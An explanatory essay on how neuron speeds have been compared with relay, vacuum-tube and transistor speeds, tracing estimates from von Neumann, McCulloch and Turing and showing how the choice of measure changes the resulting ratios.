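# Comparisons of neuron speed and switching speed, from von Neumann to claims of million-fold faster minds

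## Neurons, switches and the meanings of speed

From 1945 on, the mathematician John von Neumann compared the time a nerve cell takes to respond with the time an electronic part takes to do something similar. The electronic parts were then relays and vacuum tubes. Later writers made the same comparison with transistors and whole chips, and the ratios grew to a million or more. Some drew conclusions about how a brain must organise its work, while others concluded that an artificial mind could think a million times faster than a person.

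These comparisons divide the speed of the artificial element by the speed of the neuron, and the hard part is choosing the two speeds. People quote at least four different speeds for a neuron and four for a computer, and these differ widely. Switching speed alone does not determine how fast a brain or a computer can think, because that also depends on how many components work at once and how many steps must happen in sequence.

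### How a neuron fires and recovers

A neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that collect incoming signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries the cell's signal away. The cell uses energy to pump charged atoms through its membrane, which keeps the inside about 60 to 70 millivolts below the outside. Signals reach it at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. Most synapses are chemical. An impulse arriving at the end of an axon lets calcium in, which causes the axon to release packets of a chemical transmitter. The transmitter drifts across a narrow gap and opens channels in the receiving cell, and current through those channels changes the cell's voltage.

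A single input usually changes a neuron's voltage only slightly. *Structural and functional specializations of human fast-spiking neurons support fast cortical signaling* (Wilbers, Galakhova and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings from pairs of connected cells in human cortex that surgeons had removed to reach deeper diseased tissue. A single impulse in a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, raised the voltage of a fast-spiking cell, an inhibitory type, by 1.65 millivolts on average. The rise took about 2 milliseconds (ms). A neuron's voltage typically has to rise by ten or twenty millivolts before the neuron fires, so many inputs usually have to arrive close together.

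Once the voltage crosses that threshold, sodium channels open rapidly, the voltage rises sharply and falls again, and the resulting impulse, or spike, travels down the axon to the next synapses. A stronger input does not make a bigger impulse. Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, describe spikes as all-or-none events followed by something close to a reset. The cell cannot fire for a moment after an impulse, and its readiness to fire differs from normal for some time longer.

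### How a relay, a tube and a transistor switch

A neuron looks like a switch because its impulse is all-or-none. Von Neumann counted it among switching elements, which are components that respond to an input signal with an output signal powered from their own energy supply. The neuron fits this definition because the incoming signal only triggers the impulse, and the impulse's energy comes from charge stored across the neuron's membrane.

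In a relay, a weak current turns a coil into a magnet, which pulls a metal arm against a contact and closes another circuit with its own power. The arm has to move, so a relay takes milliseconds to switch, about as long as a neuron takes. In a vacuum tube, a heated electrode gives off electrons, and a positively charged plate draws them across the vacuum. A wire grid between the two controls the flow, and a sufficiently negative voltage on the grid stops it. Because no metal has to move, a tube can switch in a microsecond or less.

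The transistors in today's chips do a similar job in silicon. A voltage on one terminal draws charge into a thin channel between two others, allowing current to pass. Without the voltage, the channel closes. Designers wire a few transistors together into a logic gate, whose output is a simple function of its inputs. The simplest gate, the inverter, turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Most of a gate's delay is the time it takes to charge or discharge whatever is connected to its output.

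### Four speeds of a neuron

Synaptic delay here means the time from a signal's arrival at a synapse to the start of the next neuron's impulse. Physiologists often use the term only for the time the signal takes to cross the synapse chemically, which *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling* puts at 0.15 to 0.5 ms in mammals at body temperature. The next impulse takes longer to start. The same paper reports an average of 1.41 ms from one cell's impulse to the next cell's at 36 °C, which includes travel along the axon and the summing of inputs. Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*, timed connected pyramidal cells in human tissue and found 1.11 ms from the peak of one cell's impulse to the first sign of a response in the other. The figure for rat cells was almost the same, over a shorter path. So "about a millisecond"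 is a fair value for closely coupled cells. A cell that needs more inputs to reach threshold takes longer, with no fixed upper limit.

Recovery time is the time before a neuron that has just fired can respond normally again. *Reliable Neuronal Systems* notes that the interval in which a cell cannot fire at all is rarely measured directly. *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells* gives more than 1.5 ms for cortical neurons, except for some that fire in rapid bursts. Peak firing rates also limit how long this interval can be, since a cell that fires 500 times a second must be able to fire again within 2 ms. In *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) report that their fastest human cell briefly reached 856 impulses per second (Hz), which implies that it could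 fire again in under 1.2 ms. They also report 1,717 Hz from an awake monkey, but they used an electrode outside the cell, where the impulses of two neighbouring cells can be mistaken for those of one. One to three milliseconds seems a reasonable range for the time before a cell can fire again. Complete recovery takes longer, and Levenstein and Okun find that the after-effects of an impulse are most prominent for about 20 ms.

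Firing rate needs the most care because a neuron's peak rate is far above its average. Wang and colleagues stimulated 92 human fast-spiking cells with half-second steps of increasing current. The highest rate a cell could sustain over a step averaged 338 Hz, and the shortest gap between two impulses corresponded to 453 Hz. These are specialised cells under artificial stimulation, and most cortical neurons are pyramidal cells, which fire more slowly.

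Average rates in a working brain are a few hertz or less. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* reports a median of 2.0 Hz across 1,854 units recorded in patients navigating a virtual environment. Even that may be high for the cortex as a whole. According to *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, most evidence points to a distribution that peaks just below 1 Hz, with a long tail of busier cells. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites a still lower estimate, 0.16 Hz, for what the energy supply of primate cortex can sustain, alongside the 5 Hz that some authors have assumed. Levenstein and Okun explain that older recordings ran high because experimenters pushed a metal electrode through the cortex until they found vigorous spiking, and so sampled the busiest cells. The sustained peak of a fast-spiking cell is between about 70 and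 2,000 times the average rate, depending on which average one accepts.

Conduction speed varies because fibres differ in thickness. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* notes that axon diameters in mammals differ by a factor of more than 100, and that speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter in fibres with an insulating myelin sheath. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, stimulated one patch of cortex in 74 epilepsy patients and timed the response at others. In adults they found speeds of 3 to 6 metres per second (m/s) in the long fibres between distant regions and 2 to 3 m/s in the short ones between neighbouring folds. Signals travel more slowly within a patch of cortex. Oláh and colleagues measured 0.85 m/s in local human axons and 0.09 m/s for incoming signals travelling down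 the dendrites. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, find that most connections are slow and fast ones are rare. Speeds of about 100 m/s occur in the thickest fibres of the spinal cord and the limbs.

### Four speeds of a machine

Gate delay is the time one logic circuit takes to change its output after its input changes. A single delay is too short to time directly, so engineers join gates in a ring around which a signal keeps circulating, count the oscillations, and calculate the delay of one gate. *Dose rate dependence of TID damage to 65 nm CMOS transistors* (2024) applied this method to a chip for a particle detector and found a more than tenfold range of delays, from 0.03 to 0.4 nanoseconds (ns), depending on the gate. To compare chips, engineers prefer a standard case, an inverter that drives four copies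 of itself. In *COMPOSE*, Juneja, Harish and Ranjan (2026) give its delay as 3.24 picoseconds (ps, thousandths of a nanosecond) in a 12-nanometre manufacturing process and 10.9 ps in an older 40-nanometre one.

Clock rate is the number of clock cycles per second. Most digital chips work in step with a clock, and each cycle has to be long enough for the slowest chain of gates that must finish within it. The 12-nanometre chip that Juneja and colleagues describe runs at 1 gigahertz (GHz), a billion cycles per second, so one cycle lasts 1 ns, or about 300 of those standard inverter delays. The chip is designed for low energy use rather than speed. Desktop processors run at several gigahertz and fit only tens of gate delays into a cycle.

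Time per instruction is the time a machine needs to carry out one operation, such as an addition. The chip in *COMPOSE* is a grid of small processing elements that each normally perform one operation per cycle. A simple operation therefore takes a full cycle of one nanosecond even when its gates settle much earlier, and reading or writing memory typically takes two cycles. In an ordinary computer, accessing the main memory outside the processor can take around 100 ns.

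Signals in a copper cable travel at about 150 million m/s, half the speed of light. The very thin wires inside a chip are slower because of their electrical resistance.

### One neuron, one chip, many ratios

The table compares these neuron values with the 1 GHz chip of Juneja and colleagues and, for signal speed, with the copper cable. The neuron is a composite of the cells just described.

| Neuron | Machine | Speed ratio |
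|---|---|---|
| Impulse to next cell's impulse, 1.41 ms | Memory operation, 2 ns | 700,000 |
| Recovery time, 1.5 ms | Clock cycle, 1 ns | 1.5 million |
| Sustained peak firing rate, 338 Hz | Clock rate, 1 GHz | 3 million |
| Conduction in long fibres, 6 m/s | Cable, 150 million m/s | 25 million |
| Conduction in local axons, 0.85 m/s | Cable, 150 million m/s | 180 million |
| Impulse to next cell's impulse, 1.41 ms | Gate delay, 3.24 ps | 440 million |
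| Average firing rate, 2 Hz | Clock rate, 1 GHz | 500 million |
| Average gap between impulses, 0.5 s | Gate delay, 3.24 ps | 150 billion |

The largest ratio is over 200,000 times the smallest, and nothing about the neuron or the chip has changed between the rows.

Some pairs are much worse than others. The 150 billion figure comes from comparing a neuron's idle time with a gate's best reaction time, yet a neuron that fires twice a second can still respond within milliseconds when its inputs arrive. Pairing the average firing rate with the clock rate has a similar flaw, because the clock ticks a billion times a second whether or not there is work to do, and most gates on a chip don't change their output in most cycles.

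Synaptic delay and gate delay are at least both delays. But an inverter only flips one bit, while a neuron combines many inputs of different strengths, and a chip needs long chains of gates just to add two numbers. If the question is how long one useful step takes, a complete operation is a better match for a neuron's response. An addition on this chip takes one cycle, which gives a ratio of about 1.4 million. Even this ratio overstates the chip's advantage, because a neuron does more than a single addition.

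### Serial and parallel work

None of these ratios includes the number of elements. Work is serial when each step needs the result of the one before, and parallel when steps can run at the same time. Throughput is the total number of operations a system performs per second across all its parts. Delay is the time it takes to get a particular answer.

Suppose a fast adder takes 1 ns per addition, a slow one takes 1 ms, and we need to sum 1,024 numbers. One fast adder performs the 1,023 additions in a row and finishes in about a microsecond. Slow adders can work in parallel. First, 512 of them add the numbers in pairs, then 256 add the results in pairs, and so on until the sum is complete after ten rounds, or 10 ms. This takes about 10,000 times as long as using the fast adder, although each slow adder is a million times slower.

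If such sums arrive in an endless stream, a million slow adders together perform a billion additions per second, the same throughput as the single fast adder. Each sum still takes them 10 ms, compared with a microsecond for the fast one.

Extra slow elements give no advantage when every step of a calculation needs the previous result. If there are 1,000 such steps, the fast element finishes in a microsecond and a slow one in a second, and the other 999,999 slow elements cannot help. Von Neumann called the number of steps that must follow one another the logical depth. The sum has a depth of ten if there are enough adders, while this chain of steps has a depth of 1,000. Depending on the task, a millionfold difference in component speed can therefore mean no difference in throughput, or a 10,000-fold or millionfold difference in delay.

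Real chips run into the same limit. One of the test programs in *COMPOSE* follows a linked list, in which each item in memory holds the address of the next. The program must read each item before it can fetch the next, so this chain of dependent steps limits its throughput however fast the other operations are. By contrast, the rounds of a sparse matrix multiplication are independent, so a chip can spread them over as many processing elements as it has.

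Delays from serial steps add up in the brain too, but the number of synapses is a poor guide to the total. A pyramidal cell can inhibit its neighbour through one fast-spiking cell in 3 to 6 ms, according to Wilbers and colleagues. The same two-synapse loop through another inhibitory type, the Martinotti cell, takes about 100 ms. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation* reports that in mice, a flash of light on the hand produced activity in the touch area of the cortex after 15 ms and in the motor area 10 ms after that. More neurons working in parallel would let the cortex handle more signals at once, but each signal would still take 25 ms to reach the motor area.

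## The first estimates: about a thousand to one, 1945–1951

Von Neumann first compared neurons with electronic parts in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), a plan for a computer. He was responsible for calculations on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, and in 1944 he was looking for more computing power. He heard by chance that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania were building the ENIAC, an electronic calculator made of vacuum tubes. They were also starting on a successor, the EDVAC, which would hold its instructions in its own memory. He joined them as a consultant and wrote the draft to describe the new machine's logic. Herman Goldstine, the Army's administrator on the project, sent copies across the United States and Britain without telling von Neumann, and the draft became the first widely circulated description of a stored-program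 computer.

### Why a computer design mentions neurons

The neuron model came from *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), by Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist who studied the physiology of the brain, and Walter Pitts, a logician. Because a neuron either fires or does not, they treated each firing as a statement that is true or false at a given moment. A neuron that needs two inputs at once then works as an "and", a neuron that needs only one of the two works as an "or", and an inhibitory input supplies a "not". McCulloch and Pitts proved that for any logical expression that meets certain conditions, there is a network of neurons that behaves as the expression describes.

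McCulloch and Pitts also needed a unit of time, because a neuron's firing depends on what other neurons did a moment earlier. They chose the synaptic delay, which they put at more than half a millisecond, and counted all times in whole delays. They ignored the time impulses take to travel along axons, reasoning that fast fibres are usually long and slow ones short.

McCulloch and Pitts designed one of their example networks to reproduce an illusion in which a brief cold touch on the skin feels hot, while longer contact feels cold. In the network, a "cold" cell fires if the cold receptor has fired in two successive steps, and a "heat" cell fires if the receptor has fired in one step and stayed silent in the next. The network produces the same outputs whether a step lasts half a millisecond or a microsecond.

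This made the notation useful to von Neumann, who wanted to work out the logic of the EDVAC before he settled the details of its circuits. He drew the machine's arithmetic as networks of idealised neurons, all with the same fixed delay, and estimated that one or two vacuum tubes could do the work of each. Like McCulloch and Pitts, he left out most of what makes real neurons complicated, including the after-effects of an impulse and the way inputs add up over time.

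### Ten milliseconds, one millisecond, one microsecond

Von Neumann gives the speeds when he chooses his components. Relays in practical use took 10 ms or more to react, although a few of the newest took only 5 ms. Engineers had found that vacuum-tube circuits such as counters worked reliably with reaction times as short as one microsecond. Von Neumann adds, as a matter of interest, that the synaptic time of a human neuron is on the order of a millisecond. By these figures, a neuron is about ten times faster than a relay and a thousand times slower than a tube.

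The comparison was fair because all three numbers are reaction times, measured from input to output, and the figure for the tube comes from working circuits. The figure for the neuron also remains reasonable, since it is of the same order as the average of 1.41 ms between the impulses of two closely coupled cells.

An electrical signal can travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so von Neumann could ignore conduction time in his machine's wires. He acknowledged that he could not have ignored it in a nervous system, where an impulse may spend longer on the axon than at the synapse. An impulse takes about 17 ms to travel 10 centimetres at 6 m/s, the upper end of the range that van Blooijs and colleagues measured in adults. The thousandfold ratio therefore applies to neighbouring cells, and the gap is wider for distant ones.

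Von Neumann used these speeds to decide how a computer should do arithmetic, not to draw conclusions about brains. Multiplying two numbers of 27 binary digits means pairing every digit of one with every digit of the other, which takes 27 × 27 = 729 steps. Collecting and combining the results brings the total to between 1,000 and 1,500. If the steps are done one at a time, relays take 10 to 15 seconds per multiplication, no better than the 10 seconds of a fast desk calculator of the time. Tubes take 1 to 1.5 ms. Elements as fast as neurons, which he did not consider using, would take 1 to 1.5 seconds.

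Designers of relay machines had therefore done as many steps as possible at once. Von Neumann describes a scheme by Howard Aiken, who built computers at Harvard, for adding the 27 partial products of a multiplication in pairs, which takes five rounds. Doing two additions at once halves the time but requires twice as many adders.

Von Neumann thought a machine built with tubes was fast enough without extra parts for parallel operation. Serial multiplication would take about a millisecond, and he already worried about how the people feeding the machine and reading its results would keep up. Extra tubes could even make the machine slower, because a larger circuit needs wider tolerances and so longer reaction times. He proposed that the EDVAC should never do two things at once if that would add significantly to the number of parts. The design was serial because its elements were fast, and slower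 elements would have led to a parallel machine. He later applied the same reasoning to the brain in his 1958 book *The Computer and the Brain*, using a larger speed ratio.

### Recovery time and a billion times the expense

On 20 September 1948, von Neumann spoke in Pasadena at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on the brain and behaviour, where he described himself as an outsider to most of the fields present. In his lecture, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he worked out the ratio more carefully and identified a disadvantage to weigh against it.

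He began with the tube, which in a computer could switch about a million times a second. For the neuron he gave two times. It responds in perhaps 1/2000 of a second, but he held that what really matters is the shortest interval from one stimulation to complete recovery, which he put at 1/200 of a second at best. A neuron can then go through its full cycle 200 times a second:

1,000,000 ÷ 200 = 5,000

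He thought this ratio overstated the tube's advantage, because tubes that can switch a million times a second rarely do so continuously. He therefore cut it to about 2,000, which amounts to assuming that a tube is busy 40 per cent of the time and completes 400,000 useful actions a second.

Then came the cost. A vacuum tube takes up about a billion times the volume of a nerve cell and dissipates about a billion times as much energy. Von Neumann rounded the tube's advantage in speed to "somewhat over 1000" and divided:

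1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000,000

By this measure, the tube is about a million times less efficient than the neuron. Because he was comparing rates of energy use, this also means that the tube uses about a million times as much energy per action.

The choice of recovery time affects the ratio more than the correction for idle tubes does. If von Neumann had used the neuron's response time, as he did in 1945, the first ratio would have been 500. Recovery time is the right measure of throughput, while response time is the right one for the delay of a signal passing down a chain of neurons. His 5 ms recovery time also lies between two quantities that physiologists now measure separately. Many cortical cells can fire again after 1 to 3 ms, which would give a ratio of 1,000 to 3,000, while the after-effects of an impulse remain prominent for about 20 ms, which would give 20,000.

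His correction for idle time is also one-sided, because he made no such deduction for the neuron, which is idle most of the time. Omitting it seems reasonable if the question is how fast a neuron can work when its inputs arrive.

Von Neumann's estimate of energy is easy to check. The ENIAC used 150 kilowatts and had about 20,000 switching elements by his count, or 7.5 watts each. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or two billionths of a watt for each of the ten billion neurons he assumed. A tube therefore used nearly four billion times as much power as a neuron. He took the tube to be 2,000 times faster, so it used about two million times as much energy per operation. This is close enough to his figure, which he offered only as an order of magnitude.

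Von Neumann attributed the difference in size between a tube and a neuron to the distance across which each operates. A tube controls its current across a gap of about a millimetre between the heated electrode and the grid. He took the corresponding distance in a neuron to be the thickness of its membrane, which he put at about a thousandth of a millimetre (it is actually about a hundred times thinner). A thousandfold difference in length makes a billionfold difference in volume. The tube also needs tens of volts where the neuron needs tens of millivolts, so by his figures the electric field is about equally strong in both.

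Engineers could not simply shrink the gap between a tube's metal parts, because parts set very close together can vibrate into contact and weld into a permanent short circuit. A neuron's membrane, by contrast, usually repairs itself after an injury. So von Neumann blamed the tube's poor efficiency on its materials. He expected other devices to replace tubes in computers, though probably not for a few years.

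The number of elements also favoured the brain. Von Neumann put a large computer at about 10,000 switching elements and the nervous system at ten billion neurons, a million times as many. Multiplying his element counts by his speeds gives about 4 billion actions a second for the computer and 2 trillion for the brain, if every neuron fires as fast as it can recover. The brain's throughput is therefore 500 times higher, although its elements are 2,000 times slower.

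Tubes, however, are much faster than neurons at a long serial calculation. Von Neumann thought a fast computer was worth using for a problem with about a million multiplications in sequence, which he estimated would take a billion elementary steps. Tubes performing a million steps a second would finish in about 17 minutes, while a chain of neurons that each take 1/2000 of a second to respond would need nearly six days.

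### Nerve cells as better relays

McCulloch, by then a professor of psychiatry at the University of Illinois, made the comparison himself in *The Brain Computing Machine* (1949), which he wrote for electrical engineers. He went further than von Neumann in treating the brain as a computer and its neurons as relays. He wrote that nerve cells are faster than electromagnetic relays, about as fast as thyratrons and about a thousandth as fast as vacuum tubes. A thyratron is a gas-filled tube that switches on quickly but is slower to switch off, because the gas has to stop conducting first.

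He did not explain which property of the neuron the thousandth refers to, and his figures allow several answers. He gave a synaptic delay of half a millisecond between the arrival of pulses and the start of the cell's own pulse, and several tenths of a millisecond before the cell is ready to transmit another. In practice, he wrote, nerve cells sometimes send 200 pulses a second but average nearer 20, a tenth to a hundredth of what they could do. This implies a theoretical limit of 2,000 pulses a second, or one per synaptic delay.

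The table compares the neuron times from these four texts with a tube that switches in one microsecond.

| Year | Measure of the neuron | Time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Synaptic delay | over 0.5 ms | over 500 |
| 1945 | Synaptic delay | 1 ms | 1,000 |
| 1948 | Response time | 0.5 ms | 500 |
| 1948 | Complete recovery | 5 ms | 5,000 |
| 1949 | Synaptic delay | 0.5 ms | 500 |
| 1949 | Interval between pulses at 200 a second | 5 ms | 5,000 |
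| 1949 | Interval between pulses at 20 a second | 50 ms | 50,000 |

"About a thousand" is a reasonable round number for the ratio of the times one element takes to react, but the same sources lead to a ratio of 5,000 or 50,000 when the comparison uses how often a neuron actually fires.

McCulloch was more impressed by the brain's size and power than by its speed. He wrote that a tube computer with as many relays as a human head would not fit into a large building, and that it would take the power of Niagara Falls to run it and the Niagara River to cool it. His power estimate was, if anything, too low. Ten billion tubes at the ENIAC's 7.5 watts each would draw 75 gigawatts, while the Falls release roughly 3 gigawatts when no water is diverted. The river could have cooled the machine, but the water would have warmed by about 3 °C.

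He calculated that the brain gives off a quarter of a kilocalorie of heat a minute, but wrongly converted this to 2.4 watts. The correct conversion is about 17 watts. The error is far too small to affect the comparison with Niagara.

McCulloch thought computer designers would gladly exchange their best relays for nerve cells. If it cost a million dollars to produce a person, each cell would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The cells last a lifetime and keep repairing themselves. A large one can have as many as a thousand nerve endings on its body and fire or not depending on particular combinations of them, something a tube with one grid cannot do.

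In a passage on memory, he even listed being "not too fast" among the merits of nerve cells. McCulloch believed that the brain holds some memories as patterns of pulses travelling round closed loops of neurons. A loop can hold only as much signal as fits into one trip round it. Ten cells with a delay of half a millisecond each hold 5 ms of signal, while ten tubes with a delay of a microsecond each hold 10 microseconds. A designer would therefore need 500 times as many tubes as cells to store the same length of signal.

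McCulloch also gave a speed for a complete act of perception. People can see about ten separate shapes a second without blurring, and he believed that they recognise chords at about the same rate. He attributed both rates to a wave of activity that sweeps the cortex every tenth of a second. A tenth of a second is long enough for 200 synaptic delays of half a millisecond. A designer who wanted to match human vision would have to know what happens in those delays and how many cells take part, and neither can be worked out from the ratio of a tube's speed to a neuron's.

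### The ratio reaches the press

*Time* magazine brought the thousandfold figure to a general audience in 1950 with *The Thinking Machine*, an article about the new computers that presented McCulloch's view of the brain. It said the machines were "already quicker than the brain" because their vacuum tubes act 1,000 times faster than neurons. The article reported that some practical computer engineers deplored McCulloch's analogies, but it gave the ratio without reservation.

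Von Neumann and McCulloch had compared a vacuum tube with a neuron, and *Time* turned the result into a comparison of a machine with a brain. The claim was true for long arithmetic but not for recognising a house or a hand, which people do in a fraction of a second and no computer of 1950 could do.

Time did not conclude that the machines could outthink people, because it considered their memories too poor. Punched tapes and cards were more like a reference library than a memory, since the machines could not retrieve data from them quickly. The magazine had more hope for newer devices. Harvard's Mark III stored numbers as magnetised dots on fast-spinning aluminium cylinders, and a tube that F. C. Williams developed in Manchester stored them as dots that an electron beam could write and erase. On this account, engineers had already solved the problem of speed but still had to improve storage.

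### Turing's margin of safety

The mathematician Alan Turing came to much the same view and quantified it. He had already named speed as the advantage of electronic circuits over nerves in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. But that report did not appear in print until 1968, and contemporaries knew the argument from his article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

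In the article, Turing replaces the question of whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must work out which is which. Turing predicts that in about fifty years a computer will play so well that an average questioner will have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling them apart after five minutes.

Turing thought a billion binary digits of storage would be enough for such a computer, at least against a blind opponent. That is half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a hundred times what he considered very practicable with existing techniques. Most of the difficulty lay in programming. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never had to throw anything away. Because this was so slow, he suggested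 writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

Speed was the only aspect of computers that Turing thought probably needed no improvement. The parts that could be regarded as analogues of nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells. He called this a "margin of safety" that could cover various losses of speed.

He did not say which losses he had in mind, but an obvious one follows from his own theory. A digital computer is universal, so with enough storage and the right program it can imitate any machine that moves in steps between distinct states. Turing adds the condition "considerations of speed apart". A computer that does one thing at a time can imitate a million elements working together, but it has to process them one after another, which slows it down.

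### Testing the margin

Suppose a serial computer takes its elementary steps a thousand times faster than a neuron. It has to simulate N neurons, and each needs k of the computer's steps for every step of its own. The speed-up is then

1,000 ÷ (N × k)

and the simulation keeps pace with the real cells only as long as N × k is no more than 1,000. With one step per neuron, the margin covers a thousand neurons.

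A tube does very little in one reaction time. In von Neumann's design for the EDVAC, adding two numbers took 30 to 50 reaction times. If updating a simulated neuron takes a single addition of 40 reaction times, a thousandfold speed advantage is enough to keep up with 25 neurons.

| Neurons simulated | Steps for each | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 1 second |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 second |
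| 1,000 | 40 | 40 seconds |
| 10 billion | 1 | 116 days |
| 10 billion | 40 | about 13 years |

Von Neumann and McCulloch both used a figure of ten billion neurons. A simulation of that many on the computer would run ten million times too slowly to match the brain, even if each neuron took only one step.

Skipping the neurons that aren't firing may not shorten the 116 days. By McCulloch's figures, an average cell fires in only one of every hundred steps, so skipping idle cells would by itself cut the time to little more than a day. But each time a cell fires, the program has to pass the pulse on to every cell it connects to. If there are a hundred or more of those, as McCulloch's figure of a thousand endings on a large cell suggests, the extra work cancels the saving.

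Using the whole machine at once would not have been enough either. Even if every tube in a 10,000-tube computer could do a complete neuron's work each microsecond, the computer would keep pace with only 10 million neurons, a thousandth of the brain. The margin of safety was too small for any machine that people could build in 1950 to simulate a brain.

Turing looked for "mathematical analogies of function" between brains and computers and was not proposing to simulate a brain. He thought their shared use of electricity was a very superficial similarity. He also believed that conversation needs only a small part of the brain. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10 billion to a million billion binary digits, so his billion digits are at most a tenth of the total. He favoured the lower estimates and supposed that most of the capacity holds visual impressions, with only a very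 small fraction used for the higher kinds of thinking.

Even with a smaller store, the machine may not be fast enough. At a million steps a second, a computer takes 300 million steps in five minutes of questioning. If it reads one digit per step, it gets through less than a third of its store in that time, with no steps left to compute anything. A machine could read many digits at once, but the program would still have to find the few relevant facts for each answer without searching through the rest. Turing's claim about speed therefore depends on how few steps such a program can take, and in 1950 nobody had written one.

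Programs can now pass for human in short typed conversations, but they run on chips that perform trillions of operations a second. All the programs known to do this need far more speed than Turing's margin provided, though nobody has proved that a program needing much less computation is impossible.

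## Von Neumann's The Computer and the Brain

Von Neumann returned to the comparison at the end of his life. In *The Computer & the Brain*, von Neumann (1958) put electronic parts at 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as neurons, where Turing had used a ratio of a thousand to one. In 1945 he had reasoned from the speed of tubes to the design of a computer, but now he reasoned from the slowness and small size of neurons to how a brain must work.

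Von Neumann left the book unfinished, as his widow, Klara von Neumann, recounts in her preface, which MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures* reproduces. Early in 1955 Yale University invited him to give its annual Silliman Lectures in spring 1956. In August 1955 doctors diagnosed him with bone cancer. By March 1956 he was too ill to travel, and Yale offered to have someone else read the lectures, but he could not complete them. He took the manuscript into hospital in April and died in February 1957. Yale published the book in May 1958.

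### Fifteen milliseconds against one microsecond

Von Neumann gives two main times for the neuron. The first is the time a pulse arriving at a synapse takes to produce a new pulse on the receiving cell's axon, which is a few ten-thousandths of a second. The second is the time to complete recovery, which he prefers, as in 1948, and now puts at about 15 ms. Stimulation takes only one or two per cent of this. Recovery is gradual, and after about 5 ms the cell can already produce a full pulse, but only if the stimulus is significantly stronger than usual.

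For tubes and transistors in large computers he gives a range from a microsecond down to a tenth of a microsecond, which also includes complete recovery. Taking the neuron's time as roughly a hundredth of a second, he gets his two ratios:

0.01 s ÷ 0.000001 s = 10,000

0.01 s ÷ 0.0000001 s = 100,000

With the full 15 ms, the range is 15,000 to 150,000.

In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann started from a ratio of 5,000 and cut it to 2,000 because tubes are often idle. His later book omits this deduction, which multiplies the ratio by 2.5. It also uses a neuron recovery time that is three times longer and electronic parts that are up to ten times faster. Together these changes raise the ratio from 2,000 to as much as 150,000. At the lower end of the book's range, the parts are no faster than in 1948, so the whole increase comes from the slower neuron and the missing deduction. The upper end was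 partly a forecast. Earlier in the book, he writes that tubes had reached a microsecond, or a quarter of that in extreme cases, and that solid-state devices such as transistors were likely to reach a tenth of a microsecond.

Von Neumann does not explain why he raised the time for complete recovery from 5 ms at best in 1948 to 15 ms in the 1958 book, where 5 ms allows only partial recovery. Later in the book he writes that nerve fibres signalling a quantity usually send 50 to 200 pulses a second, or one every 5 to 20 ms. McCulloch had also given 200 a second for the busiest trains of pulses. A cell that waited 15 ms each time could send only 67 pulses a second, so the faster fibres must fire again before they have fully recovered. Von Neumann's account allows for this, because a strong stimulus can set off a new pulse early.

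The table shows how much depends on the choice of neuron time. It uses 0.3 ms for "a few ten-thousandths of a second".

| Measure of the neuron | Ratio to a part that takes 1 microsecond | Ratio to a part that takes 0.1 microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic stimulation, 0.3 ms | 300 | 3,000 |
| Partial recovery, 5 ms | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Complete recovery, 15 ms | 15,000 | 150,000 |

With the faster figure for the neuron, the ratio is therefore close to the thousand that he had given in 1945.

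The machine's speed advantage shrinks further if it has to do a complete piece of work. As an extreme case of a long calculation, von Neumann describes a computer that performs one arithmetical operation every 20 microseconds. That is 750 times faster than a neuron's complete recovery but only 15 times faster than its synaptic stimulation. Arithmetic on twelve-digit numbers is more than a neuron does in one response, so a like-for-like ratio would be higher than 15. Still, the figure shows how much longer a 1950s computer took to complete one operation than a tube took to switch. Fetching a number from magnetic-core memory, then the newest kind, took 5 to 15 microseconds alone.

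### Smaller by a factor of a billion

Against the neuron's slowness von Neumann sets its size, which he compares in three ways.

Von Neumann first compares the distances across which the components switch, as he had in 1948. He now puts the neuron's membrane at a few ten-thousandths of a millimetre. The gap between a tube's grid and its heated electrode ranges from a few tenths of a millimetre to a millimetre, and the active region of a transistor is a little under a tenth of a millimetre. The neuron's distance is therefore a few hundred to a few thousand times smaller. He settles on a factor of 1,000, although on the next page he gives it as 100, presumably a slip that he never had the chance to correct.

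Von Neumann estimates a neuron's volume by dividing a brain of about a litre by ten billion neurons, which gives a ten-millionth of a cubic centimetre each. A few thousand transistors, with everything around them, filled one or a few cubic feet, or between 10 and 100 cubic centimetres each. The neuron is therefore 100 million to a billion times smaller. He considers packing density a better measure than the size of a single component, which seems right because most of the space in a computer goes to wiring, supports and cooling.

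The cube root of this volume ratio is about 500 to 1,000, and von Neumann took its agreement with his comparison of lengths as a good sign. The agreement was accidental. A neuron's membrane is actually about a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre thick, about 10,000 times thinner than the active region of his transistor, which would imply a volume ratio of a trillion.

Von Neumann compares power consumption last. A switching element does no mechanical work, so nearly all the energy it consumes turns into heat. He estimates that the brain gives off about 10 watts, or a billionth of a watt per neuron, while a vacuum tube gives off 5 to 10 watts and a transistor as little as a tenth of a watt. He again puts the neuron's advantage at a factor of 100 million to a billion. That is right for the transistor, but by his figures the factor for the tube is 5 to 10 billion.

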